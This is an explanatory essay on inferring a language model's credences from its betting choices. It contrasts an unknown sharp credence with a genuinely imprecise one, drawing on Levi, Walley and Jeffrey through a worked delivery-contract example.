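# Is an AI system's credence imprecise, or only unknown to its interpreter?

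## Credences, utilities and what a few choices reveal

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is fairly confident of rain, while a credence of 0.5 would make them equally confident of rain and of a dry day. Philosophers and economists have used such numbers for about a century to describe how people (or idealised people) reason and act when they are unsure. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make many decisions under uncertainty too, and researchers have begun to ask what credences those decisions reflect.

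An observer can ask a language model for a probability, but the answer may have little connection with what the system goes on to do. Much work therefore starts with some of the system's choices and looks for the credences that would make sense of them. Usually many candidates remain. A handful of purchases and refusals might fit any credence between 0.4 and 0.7, for example, and there is disagreement about what such a range represents. The system may have one exact credence that the observer has not pinned down, or its belief may have no exact degree. Some philosophers think that nothing settles which of these is true. Following the dispute takes some decision theory, most of it simple.

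### How a price bounds a credence

A probability function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each proposition in some collection. It assigns 1 to a proposition that must be true and 0 to one that cannot be true. When two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. So if p is the function and L is the proposition that a shipment will arrive late, p(L) and p(not L) must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the orthodox view, on which a single probability function represents a rational agent's whole state of belief. On this view, each credence is sharp, meaning it is one exact number.

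Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by the probability of the state of the world that would bring it:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is the option, and the sum runs over the possible states s. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses an option for which this number is highest.

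Suppose that a language model manages deliveries for a retailer. It pays 40 for a contract worth 100 if a certain shipment is late and nothing otherwise, but it declines the same contract at 70. Assume that the system has a sharp credence p that the shipment will be late, that it values money linearly (each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last), and that it maximises expected value. The contract's expected value is then 100p, so buying at 40 makes sense only if p is at least 0.4, and declining at 70 makes sense only if p is at most 0.7. The system's credence therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.7.

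The same arithmetic works for any bet. A bet that wins r for every unit it puts at risk breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1), so the delivery contract at 40, which has an r of 1.5, breaks even at 40%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this rule to write matching decision problems for language models, with r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving break-even points of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Further offers would narrow the range. If the system also bought at 55, the floor would rise to 0.55, and with enough offers an observer could close in on the price at which the system is equally willing to buy or sell. According to the betting interpretation, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that price is the credence, and there is nothing further to find.

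### What the range depends on

The calculation treats a gain of 60 as one and a half times as good as a loss of 40 is bad. Many agents do not value money that way. Suppose the system starts with funds of 100 and its utility is the square root of its final funds, a standard way to represent aversion to risk. Buying at 40 leaves it with 160 or 60, and declining leaves it with 100. The purchase makes sense only if p × √160 + (1 − p) × √60 is at least √100, which requires p to be at least 0.46. By the same method, the refusal at 70 implies only that p is at most 0.76.

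| Assumed utility | Buying at 40 shows that p is at least | Declining at 70 shows that p is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in money | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Square root of funds, starting from 100 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Square of funds, starting from 100 (a taste for risk) | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Square root of funds, starting from 200, with a penalty of 100 if the shipment is late | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The last row is perhaps the most realistic for a system that manages deliveries, since a late shipment probably costs it something already. For such a system the contract is insurance, and a cautious buyer pays extra for insurance. Its aversion to risk therefore lowers both thresholds, where in the second row the same aversion raised them. (With linear utility the penalty would make no difference, because it falls on the system whether or not it buys.)

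An observer who cannot tell which row is right has to allow any credence from 0.29 to 0.76. If the observer knows only that the system prefers more money to less, the range is wider still. For each credence strictly between 0 and 1, some increasing utility function makes both choices sensible. In the cases without a penalty, the threshold for buying at 40 is the ratio of u(100) − u(60) to u(160) − u(60), which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on the shape of the utility function. The threshold for declining at 70 can vary just as widely.

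An experimenter can usually assume that money matters to human subjects. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) regard any specific utility function for a language model as hard to justify, and point out that it is difficult to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Medical decisions raise the same problem without any money. A model that counts a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever its credence exceeds 0.2, while a model that counts the two errors equally should wait for 0.5. A positive diagnosis at a credence of 0.3 is therefore right for the first model and wrong for the second. Recovering a system's losses from its actions thus requires knowing its beliefs, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, and recovering its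 beliefs from its actions requires knowing its losses.

One remedy is to state the utilities in the prompt, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. That helps only if the model adopts them. When Yamin and colleagues gave four model configurations, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, explicit penalties for errors, all four struggled to act on them. Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra switched decisions close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the problem was framed as a bet, which might be a kind of risk aversion. Other studies try to estimate beliefs and utilities together.

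An interpreter has to restrict the utility function somehow, because otherwise choices carry no information about belief. If utility may vary with the details of each case, then a system that simply likes buying at 40 and dislikes buying at 70 fits the record perfectly, whatever it believes about the shipment. Yamin and colleagues rule this out in their tests of belief reports by letting utility depend only on the action and the true state of the world.

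The inference also depends on maximisation. Suppose the retailer has told the system never to spend more than 50 on a single contract. It will then decline at 70 even if it is almost certain that the shipment will be late, so the refusal no longer puts a ceiling of 0.7 on its credence. The offer itself can also change the system's credence, since someone selling lateness contracts may know where the lorry is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people who shun certain bets are following rules of thumb suited to sellers who can manipulate the odds. If the delivery system treats a price of 70 as a sign that the seller knows something, its refusal reflects its credence after the offer, and an observer who combines that refusal with the purchase at 40 is mixing two states of belief.

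The assumption that the credence is sharp does a lot of work too, but seeing how takes a second kind of set.

### One interval, two kinds of set

The compatible set contains all the probability functions that fit the choices an interpreter has observed, given stated assumptions. In the delivery example, with linear utility and the other assumptions in place, it contains every function p for which p(L) is between 0.4 and 0.7. The probability of an on-time arrival therefore ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 across the set. These two intervals only summarize the set, because they don't show that the probabilities of "late" and "on time" add up to 1 in each function, which rules out giving 0.7 to "late" and 0.6 to "on time".

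A credal set is also a set of probability functions, and it may have exactly the same members, but it represents the system's own state of belief, which the orthodox view represents with a single function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee, in which each function represents one member's opinion and the committee as a whole represents the believer. If the delivery system's credal set contains all the functions that give lateness a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, its credence is imprecise, and no single number represents the belief correctly.

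The lower probability of a proposition is its lowest value in the set (strictly the greatest lower bound, in case the set has no lowest member), and the upper probability is its highest. Here they are 0.4 and 0.7. In a theory that the statistician Peter Walley built on earlier work by C. A. B. Smith, they correspond to buying and selling prices. A system with this credal set would pay at most 40 for the contract. It would sell the contract for no less than 70, because at that price the sale has no expected loss even under the members that give lateness the highest probability. Between 40 and 70, the set commits the system neither to buying nor to selling. A system with a sharp credence of 0.55 has no such gap, since it buys below 55 and sells above 55.

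De Finetti's theory does not allow for the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Smith and Walley dropped this assumption, but the observer of the delivery system relies on it. Suppose a system has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.9 for lateness, and buys only when no probability in its credal set implies an expected loss. It buys at 40 and declines at 70, just like the system in the example. It would also refuse to *sell* at 70, but it was not asked to sell. For such a system, the two choices show that its lower probability lies between 0.4 and 0.7, but they put no ceiling on its upper probability. So even if the system's belief is imprecise, its credal set need not match the observer's range of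 0.4 to 0.7.

Caution is not the only way to act on a credal set. The philosopher Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one permissible probability function, where a credal set contains the permissible ones. (He allows utilities to be unsettled in the same way, but the examples here keep them fixed.) He requires rational agents to choose among the E-admissible options. Apply this to the delivery system with a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7:

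- At a price of 30, buying has an expected gain of between 10 and 40, so only buying is E-admissible.
- At 80, every member of the set expects a loss, and only declining is E-admissible.
- At 55, the expected gain runs from −15 to 15. Some members favour buying and others favour declining, so both options are E-admissible.

Buying at 55 does not show that a system's credence is at least 0.55. On Levi's account, the system need only judge that buying is best by one of the probabilities it has not ruled out, and it could have declined because declining was best by another.

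E-admissibility depends on the whole menu of options, not only on pairwise comparisons. In a version of Levi's three-option example adapted to deliveries, the system chooses among the lateness contract at 45, a mirror-image contract at 45 that pays 100 if the shipment is on time, and no contract. For a member with probability x for lateness, the expected gains are 100x − 45, 55 − 100x and 0. At least one contract always has an expected gain of 5 or more, so buying nothing is not E-admissible. But if either contract is offered alone, buying nothing is E-admissible, because a member at 0.4 expects to lose 5 on the lateness contract and a member at 0.7 expects to lose 15 on its mirror image. If both contracts are offered at 55 instead, all three options are E-admissible, including buying nothing, since a member at 0.5 expects to lose 5 on either purchase.

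### Why choices might count as evidence of belief

So far the choices have served as evidence of a belief, but interpretationism ties belief to behaviour more closely. It holds that a system's beliefs and desires are those that best make sense of its behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. What the delivery system would do at a price of 55 counts even if nobody ever quotes that price. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who discuss the view in connection with language models, stress that it differs from views on which beliefs require consciousness or intelligence, and that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs. Hájek and Smithson, in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, state a decision-theoretic version, on which an agent's mental state is given by the probability and utility functions that best rationalise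 its behavioural dispositions. Representationalists, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe them in *Where is the Mind?*, also require something inside the system that carries the right content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. For an interpretationist, a compatible set drawn from two choices is provisional, and the set that matters is the one that remains once every disposition has been taken into account.

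### What counts as a choice by a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. Here, a choice is an answer the model produces in this way to a decision prompt that contains a description of the shipment, the terms of the contract, and a request to buy or decline. The answer may trigger a real payment if the model works as an agent with access to an account, but in most experiments it triggers nothing.

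Because of the random draw, the same prompt can yield "buy" on one occasion and "decline" on the next. Smolin and Wilder sampled all their answers at a temperature of 1, the setting that leaves the model's token probabilities as they are. Interpreters therefore tend to work with the probability of choosing an option. In the logit model, which Yamin and colleagues use to estimate error costs, an option becomes steadily more likely as its expected advantage grows. For the delivery contract this gives

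Pr(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(100p − price)/β))

where β measures how noisy the choices are. With β at 10, a system whose credence is 0.5 buys at a price of 40 about 73% of the time. But a system whose credence is 0.35 also buys at that price about 38% of the time. One purchase at 40 no longer excludes credences below 0.4, and the hard limits of 0.4 and 0.7 soften into statements about which credences are more or less likely.

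Repetition makes up for some of this. An experimenter can restart a language model from exactly the same text any number of times, but cannot return a person to the state they were in before the first question. If the delivery system has a sharp credence, the logit model is right, and the system gets the offer a thousand times at each of many prices, the share of purchases should cross one half near a price of 100 times its credence. Separate copies also keep the questions from interfering with one another, which is why Yamin and colleagues asked for beliefs and decisions in separate context windows (a context window is the text a model can process at one time). The delivery system should likewise get the offers at 40 and 70 in separate copies, since buying one contract may make it less likely to buy a second.

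Copying raises the question of whose credence is at stake. The model is the set of weights, the numbers fixed in training. An instance is the model together with a given context. The weights alone contain no information about a particular shipment that never appeared in training, and the same weights may be running at that moment in thousands of conversations about other things. If an instance's context includes a tracking record showing that the lorry has not moved since morning, the instance may well have a high credence that the shipment will be late. An instance whose record shows the lorry a street away will have a low one. The philosopher David Chalmers argues along similar lines in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. His candidate for having quasi-beliefs is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware.

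Text that the model writes for itself is part of the context too. Smolin and Wilder sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case and took repeated probability reports from each. In the two models they tested, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, about half of the variation in reports on a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. An observer who pools answers from different stretches may mistake disagreement among instances for vagueness in a single instance. To avoid this, the observer has to fix the context, including any reasoning so far, before making the copies.

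Suppose the copies share one context, the prices are clear, the utility is linear in money, and the system buys at 40 and declines at 70. Levi insisted on distinguishing a probability that an agent has but cannot identify from one that is itself indeterminate. The observer's summary of the evidence, "between 0.4 and 0.7", is compatible with either. It may describe the observer's uncertainty about a precise credence, or a credence that is itself imprecise.

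## An unknown sharp credence and a belief that is itself imprecise

Suppose two researchers study the delivery system, and both record a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for its credence that the shipment will be late. The first thinks the system has an exact credence, perhaps 0.48 or 0.63, which more offers would reveal. The second thinks the system's belief has no exact degree for any offers to reveal. They agree about every choice the system has made, and they write down the same set of probability functions.

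### Three readings of one set

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that orthodox theorists keep confusing the two uses of such sets, an equivocation he had pointed out in 1974. He calls the first researcher's approach the black-box reading, after a metaphor of the statistician I. J. Good. The box contains a single probability function, the system's sharp state of belief. The interpreter cannot look inside but can work out which functions would lead to the observed choices, and each of these is a hypothesis about its contents. At most one of these hypotheses can be true, since a system whose credence is 0.48 does not also have a credence of 0.63.

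On the permissibility reading, the box contains the whole set. The system has ruled out every function outside the set, and none inside it, as a basis for its decisions, so it may evaluate an option using any function in the set. Both 0.48 and 0.63 are then permissible, and neither is the system's true credence, just as neither road is the truly permitted one when a driver may take either of two roads to the depot.

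On the black-box reading, exactly one member of the set is true of the system, so an interpreter can assign probabilities to the members, as to the possible values of any unknown quantity. The interpreter can say, for example, that the credence is probably above 0.5. On the permissibility reading, no member is the true one, so there is nothing for such probabilities to be about. An interpreter may still want to predict how often the system will act on each member, but that prediction is about how the system tends to choose.

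Whether a system's credence is sharp or imprecise does not depend on how well the system knows itself. Levi accepts that an agent may not know its own credal set, just as an agent with a sharp credence may not know what it is. An agent can also have an imprecise credence without being confused, because it may clearly judge that its evidence does not support any particular number. Levi thinks that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes reach that judgment. If he is right, giving a language model more time to think, or better access to its own states, won't necessarily make its credences sharper.

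Levi's opponents, whom he calls strict Bayesians, can defend the black box in two ways. They can hold that an agent has a sharp credence it cannot identify, or that it is committed to having one but fails to. Only the first claim implies that the delivery system has a sharp credence for an observer to find. The second is about how the system ought to be, and it could be true even if the system had no sharp credence. Levi's own theory is also about what rational agents ought to do, so anyone who applies it to a language model is also hypothesizing that the model does in fact choose among E-admissible options.

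A third possibility is the no-fact reading, which Levi calls conventionalism. Several assignments of credence and utility might describe the system equally well, and nothing about the system would make one of them the true one. Levi compares this with a view of geometry that he associates with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A physicist can account for the same possible trajectories with one geometry and set of physical laws, or with a different geometry and laws adjusted to compensate. On Reichenbach's view, these are equivalent descriptions of the same world. Similarly, an interpreter might explain a system's choices by a higher credence and more aversion to risk, or by a lower credence and less aversion. A no-fact theorist regards the two explanations as equivalent if they fit everything the system is disposed to do, not just the two choices on record.

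Levi spends little time on the metaphysics. In a footnote he describes interpreters who draw every practical conclusion of the black-box reading but will not assert that a fact makes one function correct. He sets them aside because his subject was decisions, and they give the same advice about decisions as those who do assert it. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know what an AI system believes.

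### "Imprecise" and "indeterminate"

Levi calls a credence "imprecise" when someone has identified it poorly, and "indeterminate" when the credence itself is not a single number. Most of the current literature uses "imprecise" for the second case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this usage back at least to a 1991 book by Walley, and uses "imprecise" as an umbrella term for both cases. Seidenfeld (2019), in *Isaac Levi*, draws on Levi's complaint about the terminology to joke that SIPTA, the learned society for imprecise probability, has the wrong I in its name and really needs two.

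Walley made much the same distinction as Levi, in different terms. In Miranda's summary of the theory, *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, imprecision has two sources. One is indeterminacy, where a subject has no preference between two bets but does not regard them as equivalent, perhaps because its information is scarce or conflicting. The other is incompleteness, which arises when someone tries to record the subject's probabilities but is limited by introspection, computation or the available methods of assessment.

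Incompleteness can produce a range even for an orthodox agent. Suppose the delivery system has a credence of 0.3 that one shipment will be late and 0.8 that another will be, and nobody has asked about the two together. Since 0.3 and 0.8 add to 1.1, its credence that both will be late must be at least 0.1 and cannot exceed 0.3. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, points out that a Bayesian who makes too few assessments is left with upper and lower probabilities in this way.

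These bounds leave open whether the system has any exact credence about the two shipments together. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1984), Richard Jeffrey denies that definite credences in two propositions commit anyone to a definite credence in their conjunction, and he cites de Finetti in support. Seidenfeld describes de Finetti's theorem about such bounds as a constraint on completing a credence that is determinate but only partly specified. On that description, the bounds from 0.1 to 0.3 limit an exact number that is still to be filled in, whereas Jeffrey allows that there may be no such number.

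Walley dropped the assumption that buying and selling prices always coincide, which he called the Bayesian dogma of precision. Indeterminacy, unlike incompleteness, is incompatible with that assumption.

### Offers at 50 and 55

The black-box reading yields predictions that the permissibility reading does not. Suppose the first researcher has no reason to favour any part of the range, and so spreads probability evenly over the credences from 0.4 to 0.7. As before, utility is linear in money and the system maximises expected utility. It will buy at a price of 50 if its credence is above 0.5. Two thirds of the range lies above 0.5, so the researcher should give probability 2/3 to a purchase at 50. By the same reasoning, the probability of a purchase at 55 is 1/2.

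A system with one sharp credence cannot both decline at 50 and buy at 55, because declining requires a credence of at most 0.5 and buying requires at least 0.55. A different distribution over the range would change the 2/3, but no distribution could make that pair of choices possible.

E-admissibility alone permits the pair. For a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected gain from buying at 50 runs from −10 to 20, so buying and declining are both E-admissible, as they are at 55. Levi does not require an agent to use the same member of the set in two separate decisions. He illustrates this with the Ellsberg problem, a pair of choices between bets with known and unknown chances, but two prices for one contract are enough. E-admissibility also doesn't determine the probability of a purchase at 50, so the second researcher has to add an account of how the system picks among the options open to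 it. One simple account is that it draws a member of the set uniformly at random for each offer.

| Choice at 50 | Choice at 55 | Probability if the credence is sharp | Probability if the system draws a new member for each offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buy | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Buy | Decline | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Decline | Buy | 0 | 1/6 |
| Decline | Decline | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Both columns give 2/3 for a purchase at 50, so a single answer at that price is not evidence for one account over the other. If the credence is sharp, a purchase at 50 shows that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7, which raises the probability of a purchase at 55 on the next offer from 1/2 to 3/4, but that probability stays at 1/2 if the system draws a new member each time.

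The two cases also differ when the system is copied. The first researcher's 2/3 expresses uncertainty about one credence, not the proportion of copies that will buy. If 900 copies share the same context and maximise without error, either all of them will buy at 50 or all will decline. If each copy instead draws its own member of the set, about 600 will buy.

Real language models are noisier than this, and noise can make a sharp credence look imprecise. In the logit model with β at 10, a system with a sharp credence of 0.55 declines at 50 about 38% of the time and buys at 55 half the time. If the answers are independent, it gives this supposedly impossible pair in about 19% of trials. One such pair is therefore weak evidence against a sharp credence, unless the experimenter already knows how noisy the system is.

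The system must also receive the two offers separately. If it faced both at once, it would never refuse the contract at 50 and buy it at 55, because buying only at 50 would leave it 5 better off whatever happens to the shipment. No member of any credal set could favour the more expensive contract. Levi insists on distinguishing two decisions in separate contexts from one decision about both offers.

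Refusals can conflict too. A system with a sharp credence cannot refuse both the lateness contract and its mirror image, which pays 100 if the shipment is on time, when each costs 45. The first refusal requires a credence in lateness of at most 0.45, and the second requires at least 0.55. A system with a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 may refuse each contract when it is offered alone. Walley worried about cases like this because the two contracts together cost 90 and are certain to pay 100. Levi replied that an agent who expects both offers should consider them together, in which case it will not refuse both, and that an agent who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about. His reply works for a single agent, but if two copies of a language model each refuse one contract in separate context windows, the retailer whose money they manage misses a certain gain of 10, even though neither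 copy has made a mistake by Levi's standards.

### Which credal set?

The second researcher can't conclude from these choices that the system's credal set is the range from 0.4 to 0.7. The researchers found that range by asking which *single* credences fit both choices, but a system with a credal set may have used one member when it bought at 40 and another when it declined at 70. Under E-admissibility, the purchase shows only that some member is at least 0.4, and the refusal shows only that some member is at most 0.7.

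The set [0, 1], which contains every possible credence, meets both conditions. So does {0.1, 0.9}. At a probability of 0.9 the contract is well worth buying at 40, and at 0.1 it is far too expensive at 70. Neither number alone could explain both choices, and neither lies in the range that the researchers recorded. The record excludes only credal sets that lie entirely below 0.4 or entirely above 0.7.

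Other rules for choosing with a credal set lead to other bounds:

| How the system chooses | Buying at 40 shows that | Declining at 70 shows that | Does [0, 1] fit? | Does {0.1, 0.9} fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes any E-admissible option | some member is at least 0.4 | some member is at most 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| It buys exactly when no member implies an expected loss | every member is at least 0.4 | some member is below 0.7 | No | No |
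| It buys exactly when some member implies an expected gain | some member is above 0.4 | every member is at most 0.7 | No | No |

The range from 0.4 to 0.7 fits the record under all three rules, but each rule also allows other sets. For example, the earlier set from 0.4 to 0.9 fits under the cautious rule in the second row, and a set from 0.1 to 0.5 fits under the bold rule in the third. An interpreter therefore needs to know how the system makes decisions to infer a credal set from the record, and the record does not show this.

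So an interpreter can accept the permissibility reading and still not know which credal set the system has. Levi allows for this when he writes that Good's metaphor of the box applies whether or not one is a strict Bayesian. An interpreter might give probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that the system's credal set is [0.4, 0.7] and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is {0.1, 0.9}. These probabilities make sense because at most one of the two sets is the system's. But if the set is {0.1, 0.9}, it still makes no sense to ask how probable it is that the true credence is 0.9.

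To learn from choices which set is correct, the interpreter has to know how likely each choice is given each set, but E-admissibility determines only which choices are permissible. Suppose again that the system draws a member at random for every offer. With [0.4, 0.7], the system is certain to buy at 40 and decline at 70. With [0, 1] and equal chances across the range, the probability of making both choices is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With {0.1, 0.9} and equal chances for the two members, it is 0.25. On this assumption, the record favours [0.4, 0.7] over {0.1, 0.9} by four to one.

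That figure changes if the system settles open choices differently. Levi lets agents apply a second test when several options are E-admissible, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For {0.1, 0.9}, the lowest expected gain from buying at 40 is −30, and from declining it is 0. A system with those credences that applied this test would decline, so buying at 40 would rule out {0.1, 0.9} altogether.

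Levi would reject {0.1, 0.9} for another reason. He requires credal sets to be convex, so a set with two members must also contain every weighted average of them. According to Seidenfeld's report of a 2005 talk, Levi's idea is that an agent torn between two evaluations should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict. Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane do not impose this requirement, and the disagreement can partly be tested on an actual system. The set {0.1, 0.9} and the convex set [0.1, 0.9] make the same options E-admissible when the system can only buy or decline one contract. They differ on the earlier menu of the lateness contract at 55, its mirror image at 55, or no contract. The lateness contract has an expected gain of 35 at a probability of 0.9, and the mirror image has the same expected gain at 0.1. Buying nothing is therefore never best for {0.1, 0.9}, but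 it is E-admissible for [0.1, 0.9], because that set contains 0.5, where each contract has an expected loss of 5.

If a system follows Levi's rule, E-admissibility, and buys nothing from this menu, its credal set cannot be {0.1, 0.9}. The menu can't distinguish the two sets if the system follows maximality, the more lenient rule that Walley endorses. Maximality excludes an option only when some alternative is better according to every member of the set, and it permits buying nothing under both sets. Seidenfeld notes more generally that E-admissibility distinguishes more credal sets than rules that compare options two at a time.

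With more than two outcomes, even exact upper and lower probabilities can leave the credal set undetermined. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines someone who makes only three judgments about a football match: the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability functions that satisfy these judgments give a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. A larger set of functions has the same bounds but includes one that gives a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6, which contradicts the judgment that a win is at least as likely as a draw.

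A bet that pays 1 for a win, costs 1 for a draw and pays nothing for a loss has a lowest expected value of 0 in the smaller set and −1/6 in the larger. If an observer learned only a system's upper and lower probabilities for each result, then by Walley's conclusion they could not tell which set the system had. To find out, the observer would have to offer bets like this one, which pay for one result and cost something for another.

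A set may also be a deliberately partial description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes models meant to capture all of an agent's dispositions to bet from models that capture only some, and reports that Walley put most models in the second group. A researcher who reports [0.4, 0.7] as a partial description of an imprecise credence claims less than one who reports it as the system's whole belief.

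### Levi's argument against Jeffrey

So far utility has stayed fixed, but an interpreter who estimates credences and utilities together ends up with a set of probability-utility pairs. Levi and Jeffrey disagree about whether the probability functions in those pairs can be the system's credal set.

Jeffrey developed a theory, alongside work by Ethan Bolker, in which an agent ranks propositions by desirability, which can be thought of as how welcome each would be as news. A proposition's desirability is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Even if the agent ranks every proposition in a rich language, the ranking normally fits infinitely many probability functions, each with a matching utility function. Jeffrey suggested that a pragmatist, who treats beliefs as the same if they lead to the same preferences, could naturally identify the agent's state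 of belief with that infinite set of probability functions. Such sets seemed to him to be the same thing as Levi's credal sets, which Levi had called "unBayesian".

Levi answered with an example involving three exclusive outcomes. Let them be that a shipment arrives on time, arrives late or goes missing, with a utility of 1 for on time, 0 for missing, and something in between for late. If Q is the probability function, the news that the shipment will be either on time or missing has the desirability

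des(on time or missing) = Q(on time) / (Q(on time) + Q(missing))

The first two rows below are Levi's two pairs, each consisting of a utility function and a probability function. The third row combines the second pair's utility function with the first pair's probability function.

| Utility of "late" | Q(on time) | Q(late) | Q(missing) | Desirability of "on time or missing" | More welcome news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
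| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Late |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Late |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | On time or missing |

The first two pairs rank "late" above "on time or missing", and they agree on the order of every proposition built from the three outcomes. The mixed pair ranks "on time or missing" above "late". Levi holds that, under the permissibility reading, an agent may combine any permissible probability function with any permissible utility function, which he later calls the cross product rule. If both probability functions and both utility functions were permissible for the system, it would therefore also be permissible to rank "on time or missing" above "late". But Jeffrey's theory starts from an agent with a single ranking, which puts "late" higher. The probability functions in the pairs therefore cannot form a credal set in Levi's sense.

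The delivery system's two choices produce similar pairs. Those choices fit any credence from 0.29 to 0.76 across the different utility functions without a late-delivery penalty. But a credence of 0.3 fits only if the system has something like the taste for risk in the square-of-funds example. With a credence of 0.3 and the cautious square-root utility, the system should decline at 40. If it in fact buys at 40 every time, a researcher who reports that its credal set runs from 0.29 to 0.76, and that all those utility functions are permissible, implies that the system may decline a contract that it never declines. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower range from 0.4 to 0.7, which assumes one utility function throughout and is wide only because the system has had few offers.

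If a set extracted from pairs is not a credal set, Levi sees two other ways to read it. On the black-box reading, each pair is a conjecture about the system's one sharp credence and one utility function, and at most one conjecture is right. On the conventionalist reading, the pairs are equivalent descriptions of a combined state of belief and desire. There is then no separate state of belief, and Levi calls it nonsense to say that the set of probability functions represents one. Once somebody stipulates a utility function, the complete ranking fixes a unique probability function. So in the case that Levi considers, this reading leads to a sharp credence relative to each choice of utility function, with no fact about which choice is right, rather than to an imprecise credence.

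The argument relies on the cross product rule, and Levi acknowledged in 1999 that the rule faces serious objections. One of them uses a result by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish. Suppose that two pairs differ in both probability and utility, and that an agent's firm preferences are exactly those on which the two pairs agree. The cross product rule cannot represent that agent, because the mixed pairs may disagree with preferences that the original pairs share. In the table, for example, both of Levi's pairs prefer "late", but the mixed pair does not.

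Someone who gives priority to the system's firm preferences may draw the opposite conclusion. If the system always prefers "late", they may keep the two original pairs, reject the mixed one, and say that the system's beliefs and desires are jointly imprecise in a way that neither the set of credences nor the set of utilities shows alone. Levi thought he could meet this objection, and he was still defending the rule without qualification in the 2005 talk that Seidenfeld describes. Until the dispute is settled, the example establishes less than Levi wanted. It shows that a set of pairs contains information about which credence goes with which utility, and that a researcher who reports only the credences loses that information.

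Jeffrey also had a second source of sets, to which the example does not directly apply. He denied that real people have complete preference rankings. Their preferences come in fragments. Someone may rank A, B and their negations, and separately rank C, D and their negations, without ranking A against C.

Each fragment still carries information about probability. Set the desirability of a proposition that is bound to be true at zero. The good news in A and the bad news in not-A must then balance, so that

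p(A) × des(A) + (1 − p(A)) × des(not A) = 0

and likewise for the other propositions. If A and B are equally good news, and their negations are equally bad, then A and B must be equally probable. If C is better news than D, but not-D is worse news than not-C, then D must be more probable than C. (Someone who already expects D has less to gain from hearing it and more to lose from hearing that it is false.) On Jeffrey's account the belief state is the set of all probability functions that give A and B the same probability and give D a higher probability than C. It leaves open how A compares with C because the person's preferences leave it open.

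This sounds much like the permissibility reading. Levi nevertheless conjectured that Jeffrey took the fragments to be partial information about a complete ranking to which a rational agent is committed, which would mean that he held the black box view. Jeffrey had denied this in correspondence, but Levi thought that three features of his work suggested it. Jeffrey did not require his sets to be convex, he allowed them to have rough boundaries, and he considered putting a probability distribution over their members, as if they were hypotheses about an unknown function.

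The last of these symptoms is weak evidence, because Jeffrey had explained that, in such a distribution, equal weights on two members meant that the person would be indifferent between having to act on one and having to act on the other. The weights were not degrees of belief about which member is true. Numbers on the members of a set can therefore measure something even when no member is the true one, namely how acceptable each member is as a guide to action.

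Jeffrey also used a coin of unknown bias to show why one should not automatically average the probability functions in the set. Under each function, the tosses are independent and heads has some fixed probability. If the average weights all possible values of that probability uniformly, heads on the first toss has a probability of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 given heads on the second. Under every function in the set, the second toss makes no difference to the probability of the first. The average is therefore not in the set, and a person who would accept only the set's members as guides to action has no reason to accept it.

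In *Indefinite Probability Judgment*, Jeffrey (1987) replied to Levi by explaining his view and how it related to Levi's. He agreed that they had different views of probability and decision making, and expressly left aside the merits. How to understand the missing preferences remains in dispute. Levi suspected that Jeffrey's fragments belonged to a complete ranking, while Jeffrey's text leaves open the possibility that the fragments are all there is to the ranking. Similarly, whenever the researchers have no record of how the delivery system ranks two contracts, they can't tell whether it has a ranking that nobody has asked about or has none.

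## Second-order uncertainty, vagueness and thin evidence

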